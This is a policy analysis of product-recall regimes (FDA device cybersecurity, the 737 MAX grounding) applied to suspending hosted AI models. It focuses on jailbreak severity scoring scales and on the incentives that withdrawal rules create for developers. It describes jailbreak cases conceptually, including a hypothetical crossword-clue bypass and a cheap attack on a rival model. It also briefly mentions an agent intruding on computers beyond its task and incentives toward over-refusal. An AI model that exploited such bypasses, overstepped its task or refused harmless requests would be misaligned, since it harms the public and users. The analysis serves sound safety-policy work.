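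Applied to every security patch, that duty would bury makers in paperwork and give them a reason to patch less often. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) is a guidance document meant to prevent this. It sets out, roughly, the following procedure for a maker that learns of a vulnerability:

1. Estimate how easily an attacker could use the flaw. The FDA suggests a scoring system such as CVSS. A maker without data may instead assume the reasonable worst case, or even that an attack is certain.
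2. Rate the harm to a patient if an attack succeeded, for example on a five-step scale from temporary discomfort to death.
3. Take account of protections that are already in place.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled".

Makers must classify the risk from a flaw as controlled or uncontrolled, even when the evidence is unclear. In one of the guidance's examples, a flaw in a laboratory analyser's database lets an intruder read patients' records but not alter them. The maker judges the risk controlled because the guidance does not treat a loss of privacy as harm to a patient. The patch then counts as a routine improvement, which the maker generally does not have to report as a correction.

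A maker should fix an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible and normally has to report it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule if all of these conditions hold:

- **No known serious harm.** The maker knows of no death or serious injury linked to the flaw.
- **Thirty days.** Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the maker has told its customers about it, identified interim protections and drawn up a plan for the repair.
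- **Sixty days.** Within 60 days, it has fixed the flaw, tested the change and distributed it, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Sharing.** The maker actively takes part in an organisation through which companies exchange information about threats, and gives it the notices sent to customers.

In another example, a maker discovers a flaw that could interfere with a device's main function and has no patch ready. It meets the first deadline by telling hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. Disconnection is not workable in the long term, so the maker meets the second deadline by distributing a patch by day 60. Hospitals can keep treating patients with the device throughout.

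Interim protections must not endanger patients more than the flaw does. A maker must also address any uncontrolled risk. If it doesn't, the FDA may take enforcement action and may consider the device reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, which is the wording used for a Class I recall.

The scheme rewards the maker for acting quickly and openly, whereas a simple duty to report flaws would give it a reason not to look too hard for them. Its weakness is that the maker assesses the risk of its own flaw. A company that wrongly labels a risk "controlled" avoids both the deadlines and the report, and outsiders may not find out until a patient is hurt.

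The guidance is not binding, but Congress has since given part of it legal force. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, a law of December 2022 added a section on device security, which took effect on 29 March 2023. Companies applying to sell a connected device must now have a plan for vulnerabilities found after sale, and must patch critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. The FDA revised its guidance on applications and quality systems in June 2025 and, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), again in February 2026. The 2016 document still stands, including its 30-day and 60-day conditions, though the FDA has added a notice at the front about new quality rules.

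### Half a million pacemakers

In August 2017 the FDA announced that an attacker within radio range could change the settings of certain pacemakers or drain their batteries. The pacemakers were made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought that January, and about 465,000 were in use in the United States. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient.

Removing the pacemakers would have required surgery, and the FDA advised against it. The recall was instead an update to the firmware, the software built into the device. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode.

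Judging by earlier updates, even this small repair would make about 0.003% of the devices stop working altogether and about 0.023% lose their settings. If all 465,000 patients had the update, about 14 would have a device that stopped working and about 107 would have one that lost its settings. Those failures would happen in a clinic, where staff could respond, while an attack might happen anywhere. But nobody had a comparable figure for the chance of an attack. The FDA and Abbott therefore left the decision to patients and their doctors, and suggested that people who depended heavily on their pacemaker have the update where temporary pacing was available.

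The investment firm Muddy Waters publicised flaws in St. Jude's heart devices after betting that the company's share price would fall. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued. The repair arrived about a year after Muddy Waters publicised the flaws, far longer than the 60 days in the FDA's guidance. Sixty days may often be unrealistic for software inside people's bodies, which a maker has to test very thoroughly.

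### The aircraft that kept flying

Regulators can also be too slow to take a product out of use. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which was designed to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on that flight the sensor was wrong, so the system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

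The FAA can respond to an unsafe condition with an airworthiness directive, an order that binds everyone who operates the aircraft and may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on use. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on recognising and stopping the nose-down movement. This interim measure depended entirely on pilots.

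In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never corrected the 737 MAX's design, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

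Fifteen expected crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground an aircraft, but the figure covers decades. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years:

4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years

144,000 / 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

About 300 aircraft flying for five months add up to 125 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash during those months is about 1.3%. An official who expected new software within months could have thought the wait was tolerable, especially since grounding the fleet would disrupt airlines immediately.

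On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more probably far too low. The first crash should have made it suspect this, because the fleet was small and had been in service for only about a year and a half. The assumption about pilots also looks weak in hindsight, since the Ethiopian crew carried out part of the recommended procedure and still could not save the aircraft.

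China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for a grounding that day, but ordered one on 13 March, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that the two flights had behaved alike. By insisting on a proven link between the crashes before it acted, the FAA had put the burden of proof on those who wanted the aircraft grounded.

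The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States. When the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, it published the conditions for returning the aircraft to service. Airlines had to install new software that compares two sensors and lets the pilot override MCAS, an automated flight-control system. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

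The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. After it approved an inspection method, each aircraft could return to service once it passed, and the first resumed passenger flights after about three weeks. The FAA risked less by acting early because inspections could separate the sound aircraft from the faulty ones.

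### Where a hosted AI model fits badly

All these regulators consider how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and a severe enough harm can justify action even when it is very unlikely. They generally prefer the least disruptive remedy that reduces the risk enough. Companies have to report early. When a regulator stops the use of a product, the operator can normally find out what it must do to resume. The order on Fable 5 departed from this practice because it applied "until further notice" and did not specify a repair that would end it.

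A hosted model would still fit poorly into any of these regimes. Vehicle law developed largely around failures that engineers can count, but a jailbreak, like other vulnerabilities, has no steady failure rate. NHTSA's five draft factors are a better starting point because they cover what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw.

Under the Wheels test, a maker can blame a failure on user abuse rather than the product only if it could not have foreseen the abuse. A developer could call a jailbreak user abuse, but Anthropic had predicted jailbreaks of Fable 5 at launch. The test also gives some support to Anthropic's comparison with other models, because the court considered the failure rates of comparable parts relevant.

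Most of these laws, however, are about physical injury from the product itself. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model, the flaw harms the victim only through the criminal's own actions. A regulator would have to estimate how much the model's answer added to what the criminal could already do, which isn't necessary for a broken wheel or a faulty sensor.

The word "recall" also becomes confusing when the maker can change a product remotely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over weaknesses in their driver-assistance system, and the remedy was a software update sent over the internet. The provider of a hosted model may change its safeguards several times a week. If each change counted as a recall, the provider would face the problem that the FDA's guidance was meant to solve. A distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risk would be easier to apply to hosted models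 than the language of recalls.

Stopping a hosted model is also less selective than grounding a fleet. The FAA could return one inspected aircraft to service while another waited for its repair. Users of a hosted model share the same system, so the provider can't separate sound units from faulty ones. At best, it can restore access for some users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Regulators also have to decide when a repair is good enough. An engineer can measure a new steering arm's strength, and the FAA could test whether the revised MCAS ignored a faulty sensor. But Anthropic could test its new classifier only against techniques that were already known, so requiring proof that it would stop new ones too before Fable 5 could return would have kept the model off the market indefinitely.

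## How can the seriousness of a jailbreak be measured?

A rule that removes a model only for serious flaws needs a way to grade them, and in June 2026 the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute had no shared way to do so. Officials considered the flaw a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it a minor bypass. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026) still described its exact severity as contested. Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, published another in November.

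### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing new, levels 1 to 3 are for low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 is for critical jailbreaks. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the scale is modeled on CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10.

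Anthropic asks the grader to score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The attacker gains nothing new | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
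| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The user has to do most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

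Capability gain concerns skill at breaking into computers, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling AI models. If a specialist needed 40 carefully planned messages to get a model to produce an attack that few human hackers could write, the jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that gets a beginner's hacking tutorial out of a model would have the opposite scores.

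Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

### Why a zero on capability gain ends the scoring

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one (4 × 4 × 4).

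Adding points makes sense on a scale of this kind because it corresponds to multiplying the quantities the points represent. The danger of a jailbreak is roughly the product of how much it gives each attacker, how many things it works on, and how many people can use it. If each point stands for a tripling, two more points on one axis and one more on another make the jailbreak 3² × 3 = 27 times as serious.

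On this reading, a zero for breadth multiplies the danger by one, because the technique still works on one vulnerability, but a zero for capability gain multiplies it by zero, because the attacker gains nothing. Adding a zero would not cancel the points from the other axes, so the scale needs a separate rule. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, or "informational", and the grader stops there. Without this rule, a well-known, easy trick for extracting textbook information would still score points on the other three axes.

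The assessment of Amazon's finding would apparently have stopped at this step if Anthropic was right that other models could reproduce it, regardless of how many people knew the technique. But officials worried that a harmless bypass might show the whole barrier to be weak, and none of the four axes measures that.

### Why the level can go up but not down

The initial level is a floor. A grader who thinks that the total understates the danger may raise the final level, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

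- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the technique soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired ones to create a materially greater risk.

A developer that grades its own product will usually prefer a low score. The floor prevents it from agreeing to four scores and then arguing for a lower result, but the developer can still choose low scores at the start. The floor is least useful for capability gain, because a score of zero there ends the process before anyone considers raising the level.

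### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a computer by getting one of these programs to record a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a capable AI model in December 2021 and using it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool or model could find at the time. The jailbreak would have received a severe rating because it would have given the attacker a way into computers all over the world. In Anthropic's second example, someone uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

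The model's output is the same in both years, but the tools available to everyone else have improved. A CJS level is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had similarly noted in February that a capability considered advanced today may later become routine in defence.

### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

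The Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. In *Explained*, Kumari lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among the Forum's members. Despite the version number, the framework is still a draft, and the Forum invited comments until 21 December.

It resembles Anthropic's scale in asking for four scores and in comparing the attacker's new abilities with what was available before. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, also likens it to CVSS. The main differences are these:

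| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | One developer, working with partners | An industry body with several developers as members |
| Scores | Four, with capability gain running up to 4 | Four, each from 0 to 3 |
| Arrangement | One total, which sets the initial level | Two headings, severity and likelihood |
| Capability gain | A zero ends the scoring; otherwise it is added to the other scores | It has a controlling role |

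Separating severity from likelihood formalises a division already in Anthropic's draft, where capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real-world problem. With only a single total, an official who hears that a jailbreak is "medium" cannot tell whether it could cause a catastrophe but nobody knows how to use it, or whether it causes minor harm and is widely known.

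Letting capability gain control the result prevents high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability from making up for a very small capability gain, as they can when the scores are simply added. In a sum, a public trick that saves hackers a few minutes could score as high as a secret one that gives them a new weapon.

A range of 0 to 3 also loses some detail compared with 0 to 4, but two graders are more likely to agree when they have fewer scores to choose from.

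### One finding scored both ways

Suppose a tester discovers that a model will reveal a critical flaw in a widely used email server if the request is written as a crossword clue. No other model or tool can find this flaw. The model also writes a working attack, so the user needs hardly any skill. The trick works only for this flaw, and the tester has told nobody except the developer.

Under Anthropic's draft, the grader would proceed as follows:

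1. **Capability gain.** The output is as good as a leading expert's and could do severe damage, so it scores 4, the maximum.
2. **Breadth.** The technique works on a single vulnerability, so it scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization.** The model does nearly all the work, so the score is at or near the top.
4. **Discoverability.** A trusted reporter is keeping the technique secret, so it scores 0.
5. **Total.** Two axes are near their maximum and two are at zero. If all four carry equal weight, the total is about half of what is possible, which suggests a middling level.
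6. **Judgment.** The jailbreak has revealed a new, critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. Anthropic lists this as a reason to raise the level even when the technique is narrow, so the grader could go as high as CJS-4.

If the top and bottom of each range in the Forum's framework mean what they do in Anthropic's draft, the finding scores 3 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability. Capability gain has the controlling role, so the zero for breadth should lower the severity less, and the grader should have less need for a special exception. The likelihood is mixed because anyone could use the trick but almost nobody knows it.

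Suppose somebody posts the crossword clue on a public forum. Discoverability rises from zero to the maximum on either scale. In Anthropic's draft the total goes up, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell why. The Forum's two headings show that the likelihood has risen while the possible damage is unchanged.

A year later, free scanners detect the flaw in the email server. The jailbreak then provides no capability gain, so its rating becomes CJS-0, as it would for Log4Shell today.

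### Should a rival's weak safeguards make a jailbreak less serious?

The most disputed part of both scales is the comparison with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic applies the same comparison when it decides what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, and treats searches for those that such models could easily find as low-risk. A new model from a competitor can therefore reduce both how many requests Fable 5 should block and how severe a jailbreak of it is.

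There is a good argument for this, because blocking an ability that attackers have anyway mostly hurts defenders.

But the comparison also lets a careless company lower the standard for everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's researchers needed only $24 to find an attack that extracted harmful cybersecurity information from Grok 4.5. Some successful attacks used parts that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among an attacker's existing tools. If those resources include a model that anyone can jailbreak for $24, a jailbreak of any other model would not score higher for giving an attacker abilities that Grok 4.5 already provides.

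Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and the first stops maintaining its safeguards. Jailbreaks of the other two now score zero, because they give attackers nothing they could not get from the first. The second company sees no serious findings in its reports and cuts its spending on defences, and the third does the same. Every jailbreak in the industry would then be rated "informational", even though attackers could do more than before.

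In the Log4Shell example, the jailbreak scores zero today because the flaw is public and scanners help defenders find it. The score also drops to zero when a rival's safeguards fail, but in that case it drops because more attackers have the ability, and defenders may be no better off. A scale that records only the attacker's gain gives both situations the same score, so the falling baseline is less harmless than the Log4Shell example makes it look.

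The AI security organisation 0DIN grades jailbreaks in nearly the opposite way. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of vendors whose models the technique works on, *BM* is the share of models it works on, *RT* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *FD* is how fully the model's answers supply the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an *FD* of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10, where a higher score means a more serious jailbreak. If it worked on all five vendors and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 7.95.

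0DIN's score is a better guide to how much repair work the industry has to do. The capability-gain score is a better guide to what would happen if one product were taken off the market, which an official needs to know before ordering a suspension. But this score can't establish that the situation as a whole is safe. If a regulator relied on it alone, the overall danger could grow while every individual score fell.

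A grader could exclude from the baseline anything that rival models provide only after a jailbreak. This would stop companies from benefiting from a competitor's negligence, but the score would then overstate how much an attacker gains, because the attacker can still use the rival's model. Publishing two ratings would be more informative, one measured against everything attackers can get and one against tools that work without a jailbreak. A large gap between them would show that the problem is weak safeguards on other models.

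Another option is to set a minimum standard that does not depend on the weakest competitor. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced one, a set of publicly documented attacks that any leading model should withstand.

### When small gains add up

A grader who looks at one jailbreak at a time may miss the effect of several together. Suppose an attack has five steps and an unskilled attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

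0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

A narrow jailbreak that raises the chance on one step to 80% brings the total to 5%, which hardly seems worth reporting. Five such jailbreaks, one for each step, bring it to

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Each jailbreak might deserve a low rating, but the set makes success about ten times as likely.

Anthropic's draft partly allows for this. A single technique that helps with all five steps gets a higher score for breadth. If there are five separate techniques instead, the grader may raise their level because they combine with other open findings. However, the grader has to know about those findings, and some may be in another company's private reports. An attacker can use one company's model for the first step and another's for the second, while each company sees only a small problem with its own model.

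The rule that ends scoring at zero is also hard to apply, because graders have to decide when a small gain counts as none. Anthropic's description of the top score includes a significant acceleration of experts' work, so a jailbreak that does what existing tools do, only faster, can still count as a gain, at least when the acceleration is large. Graders would do well to give a zero only when they have tested the alternatives and found no meaningful difference, including in speed or cost.

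### Who does the scoring?

The companies that wrote these scales also make the products to be graded. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but described the company as "not-so-quietly" trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's scale invites suspicion because the company drafted it after the dispute and it gives a score of zero to a jailbreak like the one in dispute.

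The suspicion doesn't prove the design wrong. Developers know more than most outsiders about how jailbreaks work, and Resilient Cyber thinks they have reached the same conclusion that specialists in software vulnerabilities reached years ago. The companies' interests also differ somewhat. Amazon found the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and helped with the July draft, while OpenAI, a direct competitor, would lose little if a jailbreak of an Anthropic model got a high rating. But all of them would benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor.

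Who scores a jailbreak matters more than who wrote the scale. Security researchers can report potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. As AI Frontiers notes, developers can dispute a jailbreak's severity and decide how quickly to fix it. Developers' judgment has the most influence on the measurement of capability gain, because the result depends on which rival tools they test and which tasks they choose.

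*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for the United States, would give more of this work to the government. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners stationed inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal grades the danger of models rather than jailbreaks, but the same examiners could also score jailbreaks.

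Independence would not guarantee consistent scores. An inexpensive test would be to have several teams score the same 20 jailbreaks without seeing each other's answers. If one team often rated a jailbreak CJS-1 when another rated it CJS-3, companies and governments should not base emergency decisions on the score.

### Biology and misbehaving agents

Both scales cover only cybersecurity, which is a sensible place to start because a grader can run an exploit on a test computer and see whether it works. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also says that cyber threats are materialising faster than threats in other fields. But the jailbreaks that could kill the most people may involve biological weapons, and nobody can safely test those by following the model's instructions to the end. CSIS warns that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory and says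 evaluators should disclose such limits.

Some of the axes would also need different weights for biological jailbreaks than for cyber ones. A cyber jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores lower on breadth, which is usually reasonable. But a biological jailbreak that helps with only one disease could cause a catastrophe if the disease is bad enough, so its narrowness should hardly lower its score.

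0DIN's framework already covers chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and other subjects (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). It scores each subject from 0 to 100 based on how much prohibited content the model produces. That is easier to check than how much the content increases someone's ability to cause harm, but a long answer copied from an encyclopedia might score high without helping anyone build a weapon.

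Misconduct by an AI agent does not fit on either scale. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, and it might break into a computer that its user never asked it to touch. This involves no attacker or jailbreak, so the question of how easily someone could obtain the technique does not apply. A grader would need to ask other questions, such as how often the agent does this, what it can reach and whether anyone can stop it in time. The American proposal's hazard levels would cover loss of control, among other dangers.

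### What should follow from a score?

Anthropic presents its scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, but the scale does not commit anyone to a particular response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' wider safety policies have similar gaps, sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

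Findings with the same total can call for different action, so attaching a response to each total would be the simplest way to fill the gap but not a reliable one. Adding the Forum's four scores would give the secret crossword trick 6 out of 12 (3 + 0 + 3 + 0). A public trick that gives attackers slight help with a few tasks and takes some skill to use would also get 6 (1 + 1 + 1 + 3). The developer could fix the public trick in its next routine update. The crossword trick might need an emergency repair and a private warning to the makers of the email server before anyone else thinks of the clue.

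## How do withdrawal rules change the behaviour of developers, testers and rivals?

A withdrawal rule affects people long before a government uses it. Developers consider it when deciding how long to test a model and what to put in writing. Anyone who finds a flaw has to think about what will happen if they report it, and competitors may see a chance to benefit. There have been few AI cases so far, so most of the evidence comes from software, cars and medical devices.

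### Why cheap repairs encourage early launches

A software company can delay a launch to remove more bugs and lose early sales, or launch sooner and repair the product later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later*. In their model, a larger market gives the company more reason to launch early with more bugs and patch them afterwards, because a patch costs about the same however many people use it. A $1 million patch costs $1 per copy with a million users and 10 cents with ten million. A larger market doesn't give a carmaker the same incentive, because replacing a $50 part costs $50 for every car.

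Companies may also launch too late. The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006 concludes that a software monopolist launches later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The 2003 version also covers two competing companies, and finds that the one whose product is worth more to customers launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patching.

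The second case fits leading AI developers better because they compete hard. But the model by Arora and colleagues fits them less well in another respect, because a buggy program mostly inconveniences its buyers, who can refuse to pay full price, while much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on outsiders. An AI developer may therefore launch too early even where the model predicts that a software company would launch too late.

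*Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a vendor who runs the software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. That gives the vendor a reason to take more care before launch. But it can also repair the product for everyone at once, which is a reason to launch sooner. It isn't obvious which reason matters more.

The prospect of withdrawal makes an early launch more expensive. Whether it also makes a developer more careful depends on how far extra care reduces the chance of withdrawal. Suppose that a withdrawal would cost a developer $200 million and that another month of testing would cost $5 million. Under a rule limited to serious flaws, the extra month might cut the chance of withdrawal from 10% to 4%. Under an any-flaw rule, where somebody is almost certain to find something, it might cut the chance from 99% to 98%. The month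 of testing would then save, on average:

serious flaws only: (0.10 − 0.04) × $200 million = $12 million

any flaw: (0.99 − 0.98) × $200 million = $2 million

These figures are invented, but they show how a stricter rule can give a developer less reason to test. The month of testing saves more than it costs only under the milder rule. Under the any-flaw rule, the developer might decide not to launch at all, but if it does launch, it gains little from being careful. The difference between the rules shrinks if a government can withdraw the same model repeatedly, because better testing then also lengthens the time between withdrawals. The month of testing saves nothing under a rule so lax that no flaw leads to withdrawal.

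### What a developer gains by not knowing

A rule that requires withdrawal for any flaw applies only to flaws that somebody has demonstrated. Under such a rule, OpenAI's long automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 could have forced it to withdraw its own product. A developer could reduce that risk by searching less.

Legal scholars cited in an AI Frontiers article warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can also deter a developer from documenting a model's risks, because the record might later help a victim prove negligence. The same fear gives a company a reason not to answer people who report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, says he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated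 reply. According to the article, such silence may come from understaffing or disorganisation, and nobody outside the company knows the reason in this case.

A strict rule may also discourage companies from describing their models' dangers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says its assessments show that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The public benefits from knowing this. But the administration's side had cited the underlying model's power, and Anthropic's own warnings about it, when defending the order. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to run such assessments, or not to publish them. There is no evidence yet that any has done so.

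Managers' decisions about recalls also depend on whom they expect to catch a defect. Claims Journal's *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (2018) describes research on managers at medical-device companies. Factors such as work experience and their view of the company's relationship with the FDA influenced managers who relied on intuition. Donohue, one of the researchers, suggested that carmakers may trust dealers to catch their mistakes, as device firms sometimes trust doctors. An AI developer might also rely on the companies that build applications with its model, but they are less able to find a defect than a doctor holding a faulty device, because they usually can't inspect the model's safeguards.

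### Blocking harmless requests

A developer can also protect itself by making its model refuse more. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless request costs the developer one unit, in annoyed customers, and that answering a harmful one costs *H* units. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the probability that a request is harmful exceeds

1 / (1 + *H*)

If *H* is 1,000, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a withdrawal rule raises *H* to 10,000, because a single harmful answer could force the whole product off the market, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. The developer should then refuse a request with a 0.05% chance of being harmful, which it would have answered before the rule, even though 1,999 out of 2,000 such requests are harmless.

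Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. The company says it did this because it was worried about biological weapons. It says it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The block was in place before the government's order, so it was not a reaction to the order.

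In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts on the changes, and trained the new version on data that followed the revised rules. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about their lab results or studying for an exam should notice the difference. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

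The 85% fall covers all biology-related switches to the weaker model, so it doesn't measure how many of the remaining switches are mistakes, though it suggests that the original block caught a great many harmless questions. Launching with a broad filter and narrowing it later is a reasonable way to manage a danger that the developer doesn't yet understand well. An any-flaw rule would make developers less likely to narrow the filter, because each narrowing gives testers more places to look for a bypass, and one bypass could take the model off the market.

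### Do recalls hurt companies enough to make them careful?

Economists often measure the cost of a recall by comparing the change in the company's share price with the change they would expect from the movement of the rest of the market. They attribute the difference to the recall. If investors punish defects severely, managers have a strong reason to avoid them, whatever the regulator does.

An early and much-cited study, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), concluded that carmakers' shareholders lost far more than the recalls themselves cost. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, says the study covered 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981, and puts the average loss at 2.48% of the share price from five days before the announcement to five days after it.

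The finding did not hold up well when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined it in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They reclassified some of the data and excluded recalls that overlapped with others, leaving 29. The average loss fell to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, used a different method and found that carmakers' shares did fall in the two days around a recall but recovered almost all of the loss within ten days. Most of the effect came from two short periods and from one company, Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s, so a manager at a healthier carmaker could reasonably have ignored it.

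Managers may not notice an average effect on share prices, because they tend to remember single events. Marcus and Bromiley mention a Ford financial officer who recalled that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it of negligence over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. He saw no useful connection between the company's conduct and its share price.

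More recent results are mixed. Stephan tested 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each, from 1980 to 2016, and found no significant average effect over any of five periods. His study is an undergraduate thesis and leaves out Chrysler, but its result is consistent with the corrected studies. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced for many kinds of product between 1990 and 2014. It found significant losses on the announcement days, though their size varied between industries.

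Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2020) argues that even large losses deter too little. In his model, manufacturers put too little effort into quality because buyers cannot see how much they put in. He estimates that the market achieves only 26% of the welfare it could. He proposes a tax on each recall, equal to 60% of the average company's value, combined with a subsidy for production. His logic is sound, but his numbers are uncertain because he fits the model to Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate of the loss, which he gives as twelve times the direct cost of a recall. Marcus and Bromiley report that estimate as nearly seven times for major car recalls, and the corrected studies cast doubt on both figures.

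Share prices are an indirect measure of deterrence. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, instead examines the reliability and safety of cars from 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011. It found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is the best evidence here for a demanding recall rule, since it suggests that manufacturers learn from recalls even if investors soon forget them.

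Suspending a hosted AI model should hurt its developer financially more than a typical car recall hurts a carmaker, because the model stops earning money until access returns. But the developer may learn less that it can apply to its next product. A carmaker that recalls a faulty brake finds out which part failed and can redesign it, whereas an AI developer often learns only that one technique triggered the failure, and its next model may fail in a different way.

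### How a recall slows the next product

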